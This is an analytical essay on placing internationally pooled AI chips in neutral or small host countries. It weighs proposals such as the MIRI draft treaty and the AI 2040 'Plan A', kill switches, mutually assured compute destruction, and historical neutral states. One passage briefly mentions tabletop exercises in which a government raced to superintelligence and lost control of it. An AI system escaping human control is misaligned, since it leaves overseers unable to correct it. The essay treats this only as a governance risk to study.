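# Placing the world's pooled AI chips in neutral or small countries

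## Why anyone would put AI chips in a third country

Some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence would gather most of the world's AI chips into a limited number of declared data centers, where foreign inspectors could check how the chips are used. Most advanced AI development currently takes place in the United States and China, the two rivals whose distrust such an agreement has to manage. The agreement would therefore leave most of the chips on their soil unless it required otherwise. It could instead place some or all of the data centers in a neutral or small country outside both camps. That country would have to power and protect the data centers, and keep the chips from any great power that threatened it or offered it money.

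### Chips, data centers and pooling

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Analysts usually count chips of different speeds in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, using data from the research group Epoch AI.

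Developers avoid training leading models on scattered chips because thousands of accelerators have to exchange intermediate results constantly. They instead place the chips side by side with fast links between them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes these as massive clusters with sophisticated cooling that often need gigawatts of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a one-gigawatt site would hold about a million. Such sites are hard to hide. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), compares them to small cities that use whole power plants' worth of electricity.

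The concentration is a matter of convenience, though. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centers only as long as no agreement forbids them. A state that wanted to break a ban could spread one run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. An agreement that monitored only the largest data centers would miss this, so some proposals also include small clusters. Pooled compute here means AI chips that an international agreement has gathered into a few declared and monitored facilities, though the chips need not change owners.

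### The baseline: a draft that leaves big data centers where they are

The fullest plan for pooling chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found a provision for consolidating chips into monitored facilities only in this one.

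The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires inspectors' approval for runs above 10^22. Article V gives each party 120 days to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices) in declared facilities open to inspection. The threshold of 16 is based on the training limits. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could pass the approval threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the banned level.

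Very little hardware would move. Large data centers stay where they are, privately owned but monitored. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach any site within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport, and the coalition's technical body can order a party to consolidate further if it has too many sites to monitor. Each party does all this within its own jurisdiction. The draft allows transfers across borders, including to a third country, but doesn't require them. A transfer needs 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and since Washington and Beijing can each veto that body's decisions, either could block it.

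Most compute would therefore stay inside the United States and China, so either country could leave the MIRI agreement with its data centers, power supply and engineers already in place. Breakout means leaving the agreement and using the chips for forbidden AI development before others can respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen too quickly. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but they don't propose this because they want people to keep using existing AI. Instead, they propose close monitoring and a readiness to disable the offender's data centers. Placing chips in a third country is another way to slow breakout without destroying the hardware.

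Their case for consolidation also has a time limit, because it depends on nobody being able to reliably verify from a distance how present chips are used. Scher and colleagues think trustworthy on-chip monitoring may be two to five years of development away. If it arrives, inspectors will need less physical access, so location will matter less for inspection, though it will still matter just as much for who possesses the chips.

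### Earlier designs and what they specify about location

The idea of a single shared site is older than the MIRI draft. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI development and a moratorium for everyone else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The paper covers location in one sentence and a footnote. It says the facility should be somewhere secure and neutral, both politically and geographically, and gives Singapore as an example, citing its technological expertise, technocratic government, stability and strong relationship with both Washington and Beijing. These are good reasons to expect Singapore to run the facility well, but none of them would stop an army. The proposed security measures (air-gapped computers,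 background checks, biometric locks, patrols) are also better suited to stopping spies and thieves than states. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would sacrifice some security and control. *Taking control* (2023) likewise proposes a MAGIC with closed-off facilities and an isolated network, built to national-security standards.

More recently, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a non-neutral project of the United States and eight of its partners, with data centers spread over the founding members. Half of the data centers would be on American soil, because the United States is more likely to join a project it largely hosts. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches, so they could shut the data centers down if the United States tried to take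 them for itself. A neutral site is meant to keep any great power from possessing the chips in the first place, but it is harder to get the great powers to agree to one.

### The case for a third country

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the most careful account of such a site, which they call a neutral mutually verified data center. A third state or an international institution controls it, both rivals verify and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. They mainly propose using it to run checks on sensitive AI systems without either side seeing the other's secrets, but they also consider moving AI training there.

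The simplest argument for putting AI chips in a third country is that neither rival would physically hold them. A state that quits an agreement keeps the chips on its own territory, but Harack and colleagues point out that it cannot keep all its compute if some is in a neutral data center. They suggest that the rivals increase the share they keep abroad gradually and in lockstep, so that each step reassures the other. The size of that share determines how strongly the arrangement discourages quitting. Losing a tenth of its chips may not deter a rival from leaving, but a rival with nine tenths abroad would have to rebuild most of its computing power while other countries watched.

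Putting the chips in a third country would also let a rival destroy them without hitting the homeland of a nuclear power, as a missile aimed at a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would. This reasoning underlies mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement in which each rival can destroy the other's new AI data centers if the agreement collapses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the example of American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The argument is sound for the rivals, but the arrangement moves the danger onto the host country. Bombing a data center there is still an attack on that country, which has its own citizens and perhaps its own allies, and it avoids deaths only if the staff get out in time. A government that agrees to host a designated target will want something substantial in return.

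The remaining argument is equal access for inspectors. A state with the data center on its territory can limit which people and equipment enter, and it can monitor the signals that leave. Harack and colleagues note that this control reassures that state and worries the other side for the same reason. In a neutral country neither side has this advantage, provided the host treats them alike. Past practice gives this argument only moderate support. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution in 47.4 percent of cases. Two rivals can evidently inspect each other at home, as Americans and Russians did hundreds of times under the START I nuclear arms treaty, in force from 1994. A neutral setting becomes more useful as more countries join, partly because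 a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as partisan.

### The case against

The one large drawback of using a third country is that a state weaker than either rival gains physical control of some of the most valuable equipment in the world. Legal arrangements reduce this problem but cannot remove it. A host government can storm an embassy despite its guards, and Harack and colleagues argue that every verification scheme must account for the host doing the same to a data center.

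Brookings describes the problem from the American side. A foreign government can use its own laws to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. It can gain leverage over a country that depends on the site and cannot move quickly. And even if it promises to keep the site safe, no negotiated agreement can guarantee that a building will survive an attack. There is also a smaller, commercial loss. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay in starting up costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, so companies will resist any relocation that takes time.

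Harack and colleagues are less worried about leverage because they see little reason to think that a neutral data center would give its host much diplomatic or military power. They would also spread several facilities across different countries so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. Their argument is persuasive for a facility that only checks other people's AI systems, but much less so for a large stock of training chips, because the chips themselves are worth taking.

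Engineers might reduce the value of stolen chips. Harack and colleagues mention mechanisms that would stop captured hardware from working, like the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and they expect that each rival might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines. They also concede that a neutral data center faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Until somebody solves these, locks may delay a thief, and how long depends on who has the chips and how good their engineers are. A thief also doesn't need to hold the building, because chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, according to Brookings.

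### How a site can fail

The host is the country where the pooled compute is located. A patron is a great power that the host depends on for security, trade or money, and it may well be one of the rivals. Seizure means the host or an outside state takes physical control of the chips by force. Hand-over means the host gives a patron control of the chips, under pressure or for payment.

A site can fail in four ways. First, the host may take the chips for itself by expelling the inspectors and replacing the guards. A small country would struggle to use a huge training cluster alone against the wishes of both rivals, so this is more plausible as a bargaining move or an act of a new government than as a bid for AI supremacy. Second, the host may give the chips to a patron state able to exploit them. This could happen quietly, through a change of operator or unusual access for a few favored engineers.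 Third, an outside army may occupy the site, which everyone would notice at once but might be unable to reverse. Fourth, someone may destroy the site or cut it off from electricity, data or spare parts.

Destruction does the least harm to the agreement's purpose, since nobody gains working chips, and some proposals deliberately keep it available. It still hurts whichever rival had more hardware there. The other three failures can all lead to breakout. The time available to respond depends on how soon the other rival learns what happened and whether it can still disable the machines.

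Six features of a country bear on these risks:

- Political continuity. Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last potentially for decades, so the host's institutions and foreign policy have to outlive many governments.
- Independence from both rivals, in alliances, arms purchases and technology. This has become harder to find. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, reports a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner nations that they cannot belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives.
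- Defensibility, meaning terrain, distance from likely attackers, and forces able to delay a raid until help or a shutdown order arrives. Brookings notes that air defenses and reinforced buildings are expensive and may still fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones.
- Power supply. The host needs enough electricity for the site without starving its own population, preferably from plants and lines that no neighbor controls.
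- Network and spare-parts access. Data has to get in and out, and broken equipment needs replacing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, so every plausible host would depend on foreign suppliers for replacements.
- Exposure to coercion. A country may belong to no alliance and still buy its fuel from one neighbor, sell its exports to another and keep its reserves in a third country's banks. What matters is how badly and how fast an outside power could hurt it, and whether anyone else would make good the loss.

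## A proposal to build American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada

A more recent plan would put most future AI chips abroad, and it names the host countries. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen.

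Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its new ones in Canada, on the American border. This would put each country's chips within easy reach of its rival, whereas a neutral host is meant to keep the chips away from both.

### Why the new data centers have to be destroyable

Plan A restricts research more than hardware. Both governments would forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very rapidly, and would make companies publish how they train their models. Companies could keep building data centers. The extra computing power is meant to support economic growth and to allow for some safer ways of building AI, which may need ten times as much.

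This makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous than it would be today. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo imagines companies that are a year away from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. If the deal failed in 2033, they might need only a month to get there, because they would have so many more chips.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson uses Plan A's estimates to calculate how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if it started later. The world's stock of AI chips grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and roughly another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Compared with 2030, it would therefore be about 25 times faster (5²) in 2033 and about 625 times faster (5⁴) in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year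 in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

The proposal includes mutually assured compute destruction, which is meant to make the build-up reversible. If the deal fails, both rivals fall back on roughly the computing power they had before it. They keep those older chips in storage, where the arrangement doesn't threaten them.

The idea derives from a deterrence proposal that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made in 2025. They argued that any state that aggressively sought sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage it, by quietly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the AI powers because sabotage is fairly easy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,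 in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, classes mutually assured compute destruction as a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The main difference is that under Plan A the rivals cooperate by giving each other the means of sabotage in advance, instead of each having to find its own way into the other's projects.

### Kill switches and borders

One of the plan's two methods of destruction is a kill switch in the chips. American chips would work only while they kept receiving an encrypted code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Either government could shut down the other's new data centers without hurting anyone by no longer sending the code. Kokotajlo accepts that politicians may distrust the kill switch, because somebody might hack it or build a back door into it.

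The other method is location, which is cruder and harder to fake. If the deal broke down, China would take over the American data centers in Mongolia and the United States would take over the Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo expects the staff would wreck their chips before the troops arrived, so nobody would get them and neither country would have to fire missiles at the other's home territory. He recommends using both methods, though he thinks either might be enough.

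### The authors' own odds

The authors don't expect this to happen. The summary published with Kokotajlo's interview gives their probability for Plan A "or something like it" as 5 to 20 percent. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports a range of 3 to 15 percent for the individual authors. The summary's range may be higher because its wording is looser. Kokotajlo has changed his estimate since publication, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

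Friedman reports that the authors' analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A government that agreed to host the data centers would therefore have to plan for the real possibility that the agreement fails.

Kokotajlo's group has run about ten tabletop exercises that start with both governments interested in a deal. In roughly two of them, a new administration lifted the limits, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. At least one of those games used a cruder deal without the published research, so they are weak evidence about Plan A itself, but a change of government is a problem for any version.

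### Mongolia

Mongolia is landlocked between China and Russia. Since the early 1990s its governments have tried to balance the two by cultivating "third neighbors", countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea that share no border with it but can offer investment and diplomatic support. A large American data center program would fit this policy well. Kokotajlo points out that Mongolia has no AI industry and may fear missing out, and that it could ask for part ownership and the ability to see what the data centers are doing. Mongolia also seems to have some interest in hosting data centers. *Landlord of the AI Economy*, by rawveg, describes the country as betting half its power grid on the business.

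Mongolia's "third neighbors", its partners beyond Russia and China, cannot give it a route that avoids both countries. Its railway runs from the Russian border to the Chinese border, and most of its seaborne trade passes through the Chinese port of Tianjin. Mongolia sells the great majority of its exports to China and buys nearly all its fuel from Russia. Replacement chips, transformers and cooling equipment for an American data center would have to cross Chinese or Russian territory or airspace, and its data cables would have to run through one of the two countries.

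China has used this dependence, and Russia has benefited from it. After the Dalai Lama visited Ulaanbaatar in November 2016, China put new charges on Mongolian freight at the border and broke off talks about a loan. Within about a month, Mongolia's foreign minister said that the government would not let the Dalai Lama visit again. In September 2024, Mongolia received Vladimir Putin despite its duty, as a member of the International Criminal Court, to arrest him, and officials cited the country's reliance on its neighbors for energy. These cases show how easily Mongolia's neighbors can hurt it, though neither involved anything as valuable as a data center, and Mongolia might hold out longer to protect a major source of income.

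This creates a problem for Plan A that has little to do with war. Plan A is meant to make destroying the data centers so damaging to a rival that it would do so only as a last resort. But China could take a much milder step, such as holding spare parts at the border for a month during a trade dispute, and lose very little. Russia could do the same, and it has no comparable data centers at stake in the two-country version of the deal.

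### Canada

Canada is a founding member of NATO, and since 1958 it has shared an air defense command, now called NORAD, with the United States. It also sells most of its exports to the United States. Chinese data centers in Canada would therefore be inside the American defense system, in a country whose prosperity depends on China's rival.

The United States would probably not need troops to get at Chinese data centers in Canada. It could ask the Canadian government to act, and back the request with tariffs or a court order. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, because the United States had requested her extradition. China detained two Canadians within days. Canada held to its extradition treaty for almost three years, until American prosecutors made a deal with Meng. Canada's legal consistency is to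 its credit, but it would hardly reassure Beijing, because an American warrant aimed at a Chinese data center could start the same kind of legal process.

Canadian voters are another obstacle. Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot see them letting China build thousands of data centers, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States can easily attack it. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be especially hard to solve as long as the economics work out, because political deals often look impossible until the reasons for them become compelling. That may be right about the economics, but the Canadian government would still have to explain the reason for choosing Canada to people living near the data centers.

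The two hosts are also unequal in a way that favors the United States, because Canada is an American ally while Mongolia tries to keep its distance from China. There is a real risk that Canada would hand Chinese chips over to the United States, whereas American chips in Mongolia are more exposed to a Chinese blockade or seizure than to a hand-over. Replacing Canada with another country near the United States wouldn't necessarily remove the imbalance, since countries that a great power can easily reach also tend to be easy for it to pressure. Mexico, for example, isn't a military ally but depends on American trade at least as heavily as Canada does.

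### Destruction has to be faster than capture

If China can quickly destroy a data center, it may also be able to seize it quickly. The design therefore works only if the owner can disable the chips before the neighbor can take control of them.

Kokotajlo assumes that staff would destroy their own hardware, but this depends on the judgment of a few people in a crisis. A seizure might begin with a customs inspection or a power cut, and the staff would have to decide whether it was serious. At the chip prices in the MIRI draft, a one-gigawatt site would contain about $31 billion of hardware. Few managers would destroy that much on a suspicion, and soldiers might already be in the building by the time they were certain.

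The kill switch, as described, would let China prevent American misuse of the chips in Mongolia, but it wouldn't stop China from capturing those chips and using them. The chips would need a code only from China, which could keep sending it after the capture. Requiring a code from each government would prevent this, provided that the captor's engineers couldn't remove the lock.

Losing this race would leave the owner worse off than having no deal. Davidson cites the plan's projection that in 2040 the United States would have 35 percent of the world's computing power, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent. If China captured the American chips intact, its share could rise to as much as 55 percent.

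An owner that broke the agreement might also try to protect its data centers from its rival until its forbidden training run was finished. Davidson imagines the owner disrupting the rival's military, flying in troops to hold the site and secretly disabling the kill switches beforehand. He suggests barring the owner's armed forces from the host country and its surroundings. Geography already largely keeps American forces out of Mongolia, because they could not arrive without crossing China or Russia. Guards strong enough to delay a thief could also delay a rival with a legitimate reason to destroy the chips, but removing the guards would make theft easier.

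A missile avoids this dilemma because it can destroy chips but can't capture them. But a missile strike would turn the "relatively bloodless" option that Kokotajlo wants into an attack on the host's territory. If a two-code lock proved reliable, the rivals could shut the chips down remotely and would need Mongolia and Canada only as a backup. Without such a lock, putting the data centers in those countries lets each rival destroy the other's chips but also gives it a chance to steal them.

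### Whether a rival would go through with it

If the locks work and the United States starts a forbidden run, China can destroy the American data centers, but the United States will then destroy China's. Davidson thinks this is the plan's weakest point. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to hold its fire, which fear of retaliation encourages, but mutually assured compute destruction requires the injured side to strike first and accept the retaliation.

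The choice can be written as a comparison. China gains from destroying the data centers only if

(p − q) × D > C

where p is the probability that the American run ends in disaster for China if nobody interferes, q is the probability of disaster if China destroys the data centers, D is the damage a disaster would do, and C is the value of the Chinese data centers that it would lose in return.

C rises every year as the economy comes to depend on AI. It rises further because, as Davidson points out, the rivals would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to keep the offender from soon rebuilding. q may stay high, because the offender could copy out its new AI model before losing the machines. The run might also finish while a government spent several days deciding whether to act.

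Kokotajlo wants the cost of destroying data centers to be large, so that nobody does it over a tariff. He expects a government that feared complete disempowerment to act anyway. He also relies on fast detection. Companies would publish their research activity as it happened, so foreign governments and rival firms could notice a dangerous run at once. Yet he concedes a version of Davidson's point, that if the United States seemed to have a fairly convincing safety argument, the other countries might be too timid to destroy so much wealth over a modest risk, and the run would go ahead. He considers this still better than today's race, because the world would have had several more years to prepare. That is a reasonable defense of Plan A as a whole, but his concession means the threat would be least reliable in ambiguous cases, where disputes are most likely.

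Friedman worries about the opposite failure, that somebody acts too soon. He argues that valuable and exposed data centers would invite pre-emption, sabotage or hasty destruction during a false alarm, and he compares them unfavorably with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. The comparison is imperfect, because if China destroyed the American data centers in Mongolia, the United States could still attack the Chinese ones in Canada, so striking first wouldn't disarm the other side. Instead, a government that expected to lose its chips within days would have a reason to start its own forbidden run immediately.

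False alarms are harder to address. In a comment on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, the reviewer notes that radar stations can detect a missile launch, whereas a warning of an intelligence explosion would depend on the judgment of experts who often disagree. Published research logs would give those experts more information but would not make them agree. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems might eventually bomb the data centers automatically when they detected a violation. This would remove human hesitation, but nobody would be in a position to recognize a mistake and stop the strike.

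The same reviewer suggests that the rivals may depend on computing power unequally. If China's economy relied on AI chips less than America's did, China might trigger mutual destruction to gain an advantage, and American leaders who foresaw this would refuse the deal. Davidson's figures suggest that the United States might be tempted too. The chips in storage would be divided as chips were before the deal, with 80 percent belonging to the United States and 8 percent to China. Destroying all the others would increase the American lead from less than two to one to ten to one. Which advantage matters more depends on whether a government thinks industrial strength or AI will decide the rivalry. In both cases, a government could want the destruction for reasons unrelated to a dangerous training run.

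One point in Plan A's favor is that a government destroying its rival's data centers would have to expect to lose its own too. Mowshowitz quotes the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, who prefers mutually assured compute destruction to controls that let a few powers cut off their opponents while exempting themselves.

### What happens before anyone destroys anything

The plan has no formal procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve it and American ones want to ban it. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. *Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce different outcomes than raw power would. The reviewer doubts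 that either government would expose so much of its economy without first knowing what rules applied, and suspects that the plan omits a voting rule because no rule would be acceptable to both rivals.

Kokotajlo replied beneath the review that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. They think transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise case by case. That may be true once the deal exists, but the reviewer also asks why anyone would sign it. Without a set procedure, a host country would have no forum in which to object before two larger countries decided to destroy a data center on its territory.

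### The hosts as bargainers

Friedman objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Host governments have their own interests, and he expects the countries the deal depends on to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, security guarantees and money.

Kokotajlo answers that the authors aren't committed to these two countries. If Canada refuses, the negotiators can choose another country. He thinks many governments would want the role because it brings jobs, income and influence over how AI develops. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* likewise lists hosting data centers among the benefits other countries would receive for following the rules.

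Kokotajlo goes further and says that placing data centers in a country is a huge concession to it, because the host could then destroy them itself. This point answers the objection that the plan ignores the hosts, but it adds a third government to an arrangement designed for two. Mongolia could threaten to shut down American computing power to get better terms, or China could press Mongolia to shut it down and then deny responsibility. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the deal could fail in negotiations over who gets the ability to destroy what, and he gives North Korea as an example of a country that should not have that ability.

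The plan encourages other countries to catch up, which would also make the geography harder. Davidson asks where Europe's data centers would go. If some stood within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither could destroy all of Europe's computing power alone. The United States would have to rely on China to destroy its share, and China and Europe could break the agreement together. Once there are more than two rivals, two borders are no longer enough, and each power needs either access to every other power's sites or to trust another power to act for it.

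### Building fewer chips, or sharing one site

Davidson's preferred solution is to stop building chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. The rivals would then need few foreign data centers, and they would have little new hardware to race with if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. His main objection is that data centers can be destroyed, but nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI systems are riskier than larger numbers of familiar ones. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but would start with software, because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could persuade owners to destroy them.

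The other alternative keeps the chips and puts them in one data center that the rivals run together, as in the MAGIC proposal. Inspectors would have only one place to watch, and both sides would already be inside it, so companies might not have to publish all their research. The rivals would still have to agree on who is in charge.

The United States and China would also have to agree on where to put a shared data center, which is harder than agreeing on a pair of sites. With sites in Mongolia and Canada, each country accepts a bad location for its own chips because the other does too. A single shared site lacks that balance. China could seize one in Mongolia, or the United States one in Canada, and gain all the pooled chips at once. The two rivals would have to find a country that neither could easily take or pressure, and trust that this would remain true for decades.

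## How neutral countries have fared under great-power pressure

Neutral countries already try to stay out of great-power disputes, so they seem like natural hosts for pooled chips, but neutrality has had very different results over the past two centuries. Some neutral countries lost their independence within hours of an attack, while others kept it by selling or lending a great power what it wanted. A host that sold or lent a great power the pooled chips could damage an AI agreement as badly as an invasion would.

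### What neutrality means in law

In international law, a neutral state is one that takes no part in a war between others. The main treaty, the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), makes neutral territory inviolable and forbids countries at war to move troops or supply convoys across it or to set up radio stations there for their forces. The neutral government must not allow any of this, and using force to prevent it does not count as a hostile act.

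Under the law of neutrality, a neutral government need not stop private companies from selling weapons to a country at war, or stop that country from using the neutral country's telegraph cables. If it restricts either, it must apply the same restriction to both sides. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) treats these rules on telegraphs and radio as a guide to digital networks. By that analogy, a privately run data center in a neutral country could keep serving both rivals during a war, but if the host government cut off one, it would have to cut off the other.

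Lawyers are less sure about remote attacks. CCDCOE, a cyber defense center linked to NATO, reports a dispute over whether the inviolability of neutral territory covers cyber operations. France holds that countries at war must avoid harming digital infrastructure in neutral countries, and Switzerland and Romania take similar positions. On that view, a rival that hacked and disabled chips in a neutral country during a war would break the law, unless the host had agreed to a kill switch beforehand.

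A larger gap in the convention is that it applies only in wartime. A tariff, a fuel cut-off or a private request for access to the chips breaks none of its rules. Permanent neutrality partly fills this gap by requiring a state to avoid, even in peacetime, alliances and foreign bases that could draw it into a later war. Until the Cold War began, people mostly understood neutrality as staying out of wars, and afterwards as staying out of alliances, according to *Neutrality Engaged Credible and Useful* (2024).

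### Four kinds of neutrality

Countries become neutral in different ways, which affects who can end the arrangement and who has promised to defend it.

- Declared neutrality is a government's own announcement, which a later government can withdraw. Norway, Denmark and Sweden were neutral in this sense in 1939.
- Guaranteed neutrality adds a treaty in which outside powers promise to uphold it, as five powers did for Belgium in 1839.
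- Imposed neutrality is the price of a settlement, usually one that gets foreign armies to leave. Austria accepted it in 1955 and Laos in 1962.
- Non-alignment means only that a country has joined no military alliance. It creates no legal duties. Finland and Sweden were non-aligned between the end of the Cold War and their entry into NATO.

These categories overlap, since the powers that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality had also insisted on it. None of them gives a country the means to defend itself. Allison (2022) observes in *Russia, Ukraine and state survival through neutrality* that many states outside alliances, including Mongolia, could offer little resistance to a powerful and hostile neighbor.

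### Belgium and the limits of a guarantee

Belgium had about as much legal protection as a small country could get. Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed its neutrality in 1839. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a further treaty with each, promising to fight whichever of them invaded Belgium, and neither did.

In August 1914 Germany wanted to attack France through Belgium. It offered to respect Belgium's independence, leave after the war and pay for any damage if Belgium let the German army pass. The Belgian government refused, and Germany invaded the next day. Britain then entered the war, citing the guarantee of Belgian neutrality, but Germany still occupied most of Belgium for four years.

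The guarantee brought Belgium a powerful ally and helped it regain its independence, but it didn't prevent the occupation. A chip host would need help much faster than Belgium did, because an occupier would have to hold a data center only long enough to finish a training run or ship the chips home.

Belgium gave up its guaranteed neutrality after the First World War and made a military agreement with France. It returned to neutrality in 1936, and Germany promised the following year to respect its territory. Germany invaded again in May 1940, and the Belgian army surrendered after 18 days.

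### Denmark, Norway and Iceland in 1940

Germany had invaded Denmark and Norway a month earlier, on 9 April 1940. Norway fought for two months, but Denmark, which had signed a non-aggression treaty with Germany less than a year before, surrendered within hours. Its government stayed in office under the occupation until 1943, while Danish farms helped feed Germany.

Germany wanted Norwegian ports for its navy and a safe route for the Swedish iron ore shipped through Narvik. It also feared, with some reason, that Britain would get there first. Britain had laid mines in Norwegian waters the day before Germany invaded and had troops ready to land.

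Iceland was then a separate kingdom under the Danish king. It had declared itself permanently neutral in 1918 and had no army. After Germany took Denmark, Britain invited Iceland to join the war on its side, but the Icelandic government declined. Britain had no quarrel with Iceland, but its marines landed in Reykjavik on 10 May 1940, mainly to keep Germany out. Iceland protested, and Britain promised to pay compensation and leave when the war ended. American troops began to take over from the British in July 1941, five months before the United States entered the war.

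A chip host could face the same danger from a friendly power. If American officials came to believe that China was about to seize data centers in a neutral country, they would have a strong reason to send troops first, even if they did not want to break the agreement and had no complaint about the host. Chinese officials who saw those troops preparing would have the same reason to act first.

### How Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of the war

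Sweden and Switzerland kept their governments and all their territory throughout the Second World War. They armed heavily and gave Germany much of what it might otherwise have invaded them to get.

Sweden sold Germany up to about 10 million tonnes of iron ore a year. From the summer of 1940 it let German soldiers cross the country by train to and from occupied Norway, and they made about two million such journeys over three years. In June 1941 it let a fully armed division of about 15,000 men travel from Norway to Finland to join the attack on the Soviet Union. The Hague Convention forbids such troop movements. Sweden ended the transit in August 1943, when its own army was stronger and Germany was losing the war.

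After France fell in June 1940, Germany and its ally Italy controlled almost all the territory around Switzerland. The Swiss had mobilized about 450,000 people, roughly a tenth of the population. They planned to fight from the Alps and prepared to blow up the railway tunnels connecting Germany with Italy. They also kept the tunnels open to German coal and other freight, though not to German troops. Swiss firms sold Germany weapons and machinery, and the Swiss central bank bought gold from Germany's central bank.

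Historians disagree about how much the Swiss army deterred Germany and how much trade made an invasion unnecessary. The tunnels probably contributed in both ways, because Germany could use them while Switzerland was at peace and would have lost them by attacking. A chip host that could reliably wreck its chips could make a similar threat. But it could not copy the rest of the Swiss policy, which was to let German trains use the tunnels, leaving Germany little need to capture them.

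### Neutrality as part of a settlement

Austria and Laos became neutral after the Second World War through settlements that the great powers negotiated between them. Agreements to pool chips would resemble these settlements more than Sweden's declaration of neutrality in 1939, because the great powers would also negotiate the host's status.

American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied Austria since 1945. In April 1955 Austrian leaders promised Moscow that the country would adopt permanent neutrality on the Swiss model. In May the four powers signed a treaty restoring Austria's independence, and their troops left by October. Austria's parliament then passed a constitutional law that ruled out military alliances and foreign bases. The powers recognized this neutrality but did not promise to defend it. Austria paid the Soviet Union, partly in oil, to recover businesses that Soviet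 authorities had taken over as German property. Its neutrality has lasted more than 70 years.

Three armed factions were fighting for control of Laos, with American, Soviet and North Vietnamese support. A 14-nation conference in Geneva produced a declaration of Laotian neutrality in July 1962. Foreign troops had to leave, and inspectors from India, Canada and Poland were to check that they did. The United States withdrew its 666 military advisers. The inspectors counted only 40 of the thousands of North Vietnamese soldiers leaving, and they could rarely enter the areas that the communist faction held. North Vietnam went on using Laos to supply its war in South Vietnam. The United States armed a secret force in Laos and dropped more than two million tons of bombs there between 1964 and 1973. The communists took over the government in 1975.

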